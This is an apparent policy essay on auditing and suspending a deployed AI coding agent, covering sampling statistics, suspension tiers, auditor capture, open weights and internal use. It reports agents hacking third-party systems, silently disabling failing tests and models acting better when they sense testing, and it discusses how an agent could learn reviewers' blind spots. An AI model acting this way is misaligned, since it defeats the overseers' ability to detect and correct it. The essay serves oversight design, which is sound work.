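Anthropic's letter would give auditors the kind of access a bank's external auditors have, with limits on sensitive customer data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). Those limits should hide details within a session. If they excluded all hospitals or banks, the auditor could not estimate how often the agent failed there.

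The standard distinguishes two kinds of failure. It allows no *serious actions*, in which the agent breaks into, changes or posts on a third party's system without permission. It tolerates *lesser failures* in 0.1 percent of sessions. These include running a command that needed approval, editing files outside the assigned folder, or switching off a failing test without telling the user.

A random sample is a poor way to find serious actions, because about 231 would have to happen before the auditor had a 50% chance of drawing one. A program therefore searches the command records of all two million sessions for signs of serious actions. The auditor also publishes a contact address for outsiders, which would have given the administrator of the German wiki someone to contact.

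People must confirm a serious action before it leads to a suspension. Suppose the program flags 40 harmless sessions a week and a reviewer wrongly confirms one in 100 of them. A single reviewer would cause about 21 false stops a year. If two reviewers had to confirm each action and judged independently, there would be about one false stop every five years. In practice, both might misread the same ambiguous record, so the auditor also asks the customer whether the system's owner had permitted the action, as in an authorised security test. The session stays frozen while the company has two hours to produce evidence of permission, after which the auditor decides without it.

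The longer a suspension lasts and the more it covers, the more senior the person who has to approve it:

| What stops | Grounds | Who signs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A credible alert | The reviewer on shift | 24 hours |
| One tool | One confirmed serious action, or too many lesser failures | The auditor's duty officer | 72 hours |
| One customer group | Confirmed failures that occur only in that group | The auditor's duty officer | 72 hours |
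| The whole model | Serious actions continue with the tool off, or the company can't show that it is off | A named official at the regulator | 72 hours, then a court must approve |

The regulator can extend a suspension of a tool or customer group by up to 14 days at a time, with written reasons. If the agent used its internet connection to break into a stranger's server, it loses that connection but can still edit code.

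Even a very reliable agent would break the rule on serious actions fairly often. If it took one such action in every 10 million sessions, it would break the rule about ten times a year. If each violation led to a three-day suspension, the agent would be without its internet connection for about a month a year. Each suspension would follow a real violation, but customers would still suffer. The company could shorten the suspensions by preparing a safer mode in advance, such as one in which the agent can reach only addresses the customer has approved.

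After a serious action, the company searches older records for the same behaviour and warns the owners of any systems the agent entered. The search covers the previous 30 days until the company knows when the fault began. Code from sessions in which the agent used the suspended tool is marked "not yet checked", but only changes to logins, payments or personal data are held. If the tool was suspended for lesser failures, holding more of the code would be excessive, because at a failure rate of 0.3 percent, 997 of every 1,000 marked sessions would be sound.

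The restart conditions depend on the failure. After a serious action, the company must add a technical barrier, such as the approved list of addresses, and the auditor must try and fail to get around it. After too many lesser failures, volunteers use the repaired agent and approve each command. The auditor reads 6,300 of these sessions and allows at most two failures. An agent that still fails at the tolerated rate would pass about 5 percent of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of that rate would pass about 97 percent of the time. The test is deliberately strict, so an agent that fails at half the tolerated rate would pass only 39 percent of the time, even though it meets the standard. If it didn't pass, the company would have to collect more evidence. When the conditions are met, a named officer who played no part in the suspension lifts it.

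The company or an affected customer can appeal to a technical panel appointed by the regulator. The suspension stays in force during the appeal, but the panel must decide within 48 hours, so a successful appeal can still shorten a three-day suspension. Either side can then go to court.

### How many lesser failures should stop the agent

At the tolerated rate of 0.1 percent, a sample of 6,000 sessions contains six lesser failures on average. Suppose the auditor suspends the tool concerned after 12 or more. By the binomial formula, an agent at exactly the tolerated rate would reach 12 in about 2.0 percent of weeks. That sounds safe, but the chance of at least one false stop in 52 weeks is

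$$1 - (1 - 0.020)^{52} \approx 0.65$$

An agent at half the tolerated rate has only a 0.4 percent chance of a false stop in a year, so the company can protect itself by keeping its agent well below the limit. Still, a rule that would probably stop an acceptable agent within a year would be hard to defend.

The auditor can raise the limit to 16, or keep it at 12 and draw a second sample of 6,000 sessions from the same week before deciding:

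| Rule for a stop | False stop within a year, at 0.1% | Stop for one week's failures, at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more in one sample | 65% | 94.5% |
| 16 or more in one sample | 2.6% | 71% |
| 12 or more in each of two samples | 2.1% | 89% |

The second sample is a much better remedy, and an agent at the tolerated rate would need one only about once a year. But reading it takes the same reviewers another week, during which an agent failing at 0.3 percent produces about 6,000 more bad sessions. Until the auditor has finished, the agent should therefore ask users before running any command outside its assigned folder. The auditor can skip the second sample if the first contains 20 or more failures, which an agent at the tolerated rate would produce about once in 200,000 weeks.

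A sequential rule is faster because the auditor can act on each day's readings. With the betting test, the auditor starts a new stake of 1 each week and keeps the old ones running. A failure is three times as likely when the failure rate is 0.3 percent as when it is 0.1 percent, so each failure triples every running stake. Each clean session reduces every running stake by about 0.2 percent. The auditor suspends the tool when any stake reaches 1,040. With an acceptable agent, a given stake has at most a 1 in 1,040 chance of ever reaching that level, so the chance of a false stop from the 52 stakes started in a year is at most 5 percent.

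If the agent's failure rate rises to 0.3 percent at the start of a week, the new stake reaches 1,040 after 5,400 to 6,200 readings on average, or about a week. At 1 percent, it takes fewer than 900 readings, or about a day. This test is better for an auditor who fears sudden deterioration after software updates, but the illustrative design uses "twelve failures, twice" because that rule is easier to explain to a company or a judge.

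### When hospitals and firms depend on the agent

A hospital may use the agent to repair its scheduling software. If the auditor suspends a tool during a repair, patients could be harmed immediately, even though the failure that led to the suspension may have hurt nobody. For customers like this, the power to suspend tools could make the agent less safe to rely on.

The best reply is to keep some service running. The company can put customers back on the last version that passed its audits, provided that version doesn't share the fault. After a lesser failure, the auditor can also exempt a hospital for a few days if its staff approve every command. This exemption is too risky after a serious failure, because a tired employee may approve a harmful command by mistake. Hospitals should also keep a tested alternative from another provider, because the agent would sometimes be down even without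 an auditor.

These measures work better for tools than for a whole model. Infobae reports that Anthropic thinks withdrawing a complete model makes sense only in extreme situations. News reports differ on how far the company's objection goes. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposes a mandatory switch for shutting down an entire model. Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* reports that the company's letter accepted that every leading company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. Anthropic would lose revenue from broad stops, but the argument for narrow ones is sound as long as the fault is in a tool. If the fault is in the weights, as with Fable's hacking skill, the regulator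 may still need the power to suspend the whole model.

### Political misuse

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a president can already take a model off the market on a whim, because no statute sets a threshold, requires published reasons or provides an appeal. It warns that an administration could use such a power against a company whose model it considers "too woke". Cato also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

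Voluntary agreements don't solve this. The White House and several AI companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in October 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other governance questions open. Cato adds that it is unclear which agency judges whether companies keep such commitments.

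The illustrative design limits the grounds for suspension to actions the agent took and excludes the opinions in its answers. Suspensions also expire and come with written reasons. Sampling also helps, because the auditor applies the same rule to every developer and the results are comparable. A regulator that stopped one company after 12 failures and ignored 30 at another would have to justify the difference.

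The design can't stop an administration from using a different power, such as another export-control letter like the one in June.

### Capture of the auditor

Even honest outside testing can fail to change anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The power to suspend deployments would be one such tool, but it would also give a company more reason to want a friendly auditor.

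Anthropic's letter to California offers a good solution to this problem. Companies would pay into a state-run fund, and officials would rate auditors on their reasoning and their record of finding risks. The state could require companies to use at least one highly rated auditor, or assign one by lot or in rotation, Infobae reports. The company's federal draft is weaker because, according to Mehr News, it would let laboratories pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. In Gujarat, auditors didn't need result-based pay to report false readings, because the plants could choose whom to hire next time.

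The illustrative design also borrows Gujarat's repeated readings. A second firm rereads a random tenth of the 6,000 sessions without seeing the first firm's verdicts. Suppose the agent fails in 0.3 percent of sessions, so that a typical sample contains 18 failures, and the first firm hides half of them to keep its count below 12. The second firm would have a 59 percent chance of finding at least one hidden failure in the first week and about a 97 percent chance within four weeks. One discrepancy could be an honest mistake, but several in the company's favour would justify an investigation.

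Whistleblowers could expose what both firms miss. California's report recommends extending protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. An auditor's staff should have the same protection.

Bogen's organisation also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because small ones can't afford to follow them. This objection is stronger than it may look, because the sample needed for a given certainty depends very little on the size of the service. A start-up with 20,000 sessions a week would need almost as many sessions read as a company with two million. The regulator could let small developers build up their samples over several months, which would slow detection, or apply the rule only to services above a certain number of sessions.

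### Agents that behave better when they detect scrutiny

Many recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

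Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5 percent of the time, while the model put such awareness into words 0.8 percent of the time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal states. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this access, but the experiments it cites couldn't have been done without it.

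This objection is serious for tests before release but weaker for the weekly sample, which comes from real work. The agent may well know that somebody could read any session. If it behaves well in all of them for that reason, customers get the behaviour they want. The remaining danger is that the agent learns which failures reviewers overlook, or misbehaves only when it believes the records are off. Keeping records on separate servers and occasionally examining the model's internal states would make both harder, but neither measure would give certainty.

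The objection is strongest at the restart. When a company replays old failures in a simulation, the agent may behave well because it recognises the simulation. If test awareness lowered the measured failure rate by the same ratio as it did for o3, an agent measured at the 0.1 percent tolerance would actually fail about 0.18 percent of the time. Apollo's tests were designed to provoke covert actions, so the ratio may not carry over to ordinary coding. The risk is still a good reason to require real sessions with volunteers as well as replays.

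### Use inside the company

Several proposals would not cover the kind of failure that prompted them. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The breach, however, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

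Gomez and colleagues observed in 2025 that external assurance still largely did not cover the internal use of frontier models before deployment. Newer proposals address this stage. Anthropic would let a court halt a model's internal use or further development, and OpenAI's letter supports technical checks when serious risks arise during training, testing or internal use. California's governor describes the state's recommendations as requiring independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

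The auditor of the coding agent should sample internal sessions separately. If the company's own staff and tests account for 20,000 of the two million weekly sessions, the main sample would include only about 60 of them. Sampling 2,000 more would raise the share of internal sessions read to more than 10 percent and increase the total reading by a third. Most of the known failures of 2026 happened in internal sessions, so leaving them out would defeat much of the audit's purpose. Companies will object that these sessions contain their most valuable research, which is a reason for strict secrecy in the clean room.

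An internal suspension also needs different grounds, because researchers sometimes want a model to misbehave in order to study it. The standard should allow forbidden actions inside a sealed test and count a failure only when the agent reaches a system outside the test. By that standard, OpenAI's agents failed as soon as they reached the open internet, before they attacked anybody.

### Published weights

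If the company publishes the agent's weights, the auditor can suspend only the company's own service. OpenAI's letter proposes dividing responsibility for stopping AI systems among developers, computing providers and the companies that deploy a model, according to what each controls.

Under that approach, auditors could sample the large services that run published models for many customers, and suspend them one at a time. This would cover much commercial use but not a criminal running a model on a private server. It would also give developers a reason to publish their weights, since doing so would let them escape most of the stop power.

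The best response is to audit open-weight models more thoroughly before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A limited release on the company's servers before publishing the weights, with weekly samples, would provide some evidence of how the model behaves in real use. It wouldn't show what the model would do after somebody removed its safeguards, so the auditor would have to test that too. Sampled audits can therefore help decide whether to publish the weights, but they offer little control afterwards.

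### Should the auditor stop the agent or refer the case?

Most current proposals let auditors report a danger but leave it to officials or courts to suspend a deployment. Under Anthropic's California proposal, evaluators would report to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophe.

Its federal draft gives evaluators up to 72 hours after an evaluation ends to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Mehr News. The department could then ask a judge to stop the model, but no agency could suspend a model alone. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security itself order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

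There are good reasons to prefer a referral. An official answers to elected leaders and must follow public rules, while a private auditor may also work for the company's competitors. An auditor that could cost a company millions by its own decision would also face lawsuits and heavy pressure to ignore problems. Staff might speak less openly to someone who could suspend their work. In the United States, a private firm given this power by statute would probably face a constitutional challenge, because courts expect a government agency to supervise private bodies that exercise public authority.

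The main drawback of a referral is delay. An agent that fails in 0.3 percent of its sessions fails about 860 times a day. If the auditor took three days to report and a court took five to rule, there would be almost 6,900 more failures in the meantime. That may be acceptable for lesser failures, but not for a serious action, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. An official may also do nothing, as the record of violations at Jarratt shows.

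A deadline can force a decision, but the law must also specify what happens if the official misses it. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would require the NSA to review powerful models before release and to finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the agency missed that deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That protects a developer from agency delay when nobody has found a fault. It makes much less sense to let an agent continue because an official missed a deadline once an auditor has confirmed a break-in.

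It is better to divide the power by scope, as meat inspection does. The coding agent's auditor can suspend a session, a tool or a customer group and must refer the case to the regulator immediately. The regulator has 72 hours to extend or end the suspension, with written reasons either way. If it does neither, the suspension continues for another 72 hours and then lapses. The second period keeps the company from simply waiting out the first deadline, and the lapse keeps a tool from staying off indefinitely because an official failed to act. The clock stops while the auditor is waiting for records it has requested, so the company can't withhold evidence until time runs out.

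Only the regulator can suspend the whole model. A mistaken auditor could therefore suspend only one tool or one customer group, for at most six days, not counting delays the company caused. A company could accept the auditor's part of this arrangement by contract without waiting for a law, but it could end the contract after the first suspension.
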